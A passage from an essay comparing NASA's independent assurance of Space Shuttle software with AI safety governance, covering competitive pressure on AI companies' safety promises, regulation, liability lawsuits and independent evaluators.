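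OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish staff for disclosing secrets, even to an evaluator it invited. But if staff don't know what they may tell an evaluator, they will probably tell it less. Written rules agreed with the evaluator beforehand would protect both sides.

### One customer or many competitors

NASA was the Shuttle group's only customer, and a knowledgeable one. It wrote the requirements, had its own laboratory test the result, and did not have to launch before a rival. One of the group's programmers, Quinn Larson, left to automate saws at the chip maker Micron. He told Fishman that there were no meetings or records at Micron and that speed mattered most. He returned to the Shuttle group after about seven months. He worked very differently in the two jobs because his employers wanted different things.

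AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that this race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Until February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. It then replaced this promise with a condition that is harder to trigger, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, blamed competition, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would now pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same.

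*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints in full a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the company's record. Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry, and lists costly decisions such as adopting strong safeguards against biological weapons. Competition has not removed all spending on safety, but a safety promise is weaker than a contract with NASA if the company can withdraw it when rivals get ahead.

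Organisations can face pressure to reduce rigour even without competition. NASA had no rival for the Shuttle and still tried to save $3.2 million by ending the outside check. Outsiders had to stop it twice, first in Congress and then through the committee.

Regulation could make AI developers pay for expensive assurance, as it does aircraft makers. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but they cannot sell an aircraft without approval, and their rivals must pay for assurance too. Amodei now wants legislation for AI, and writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

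Lawsuits can also make carelessness expensive. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Liability works best when victims can show who hurt them and the company can afford to pay. It is a weaker incentive against a rare catastrophe, which could cost more than any company owns.

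Independence may be the cheapest part of Shuttle-style assurance for a regulator to demand. The 1993 committee noted that many of its recommendations needed no extra money, only new reporting lines and more authority for existing organisations. A regulator could choose the evaluators, control their budgets, and forbid companies to withdraw silently or to redact evidence from the regulator's copy. The public version could leave out commercial secrets. These measures would let somebody other than a chatbot's developer decide whether the evidence is good enough, though they would not give the chatbot a complete specification.
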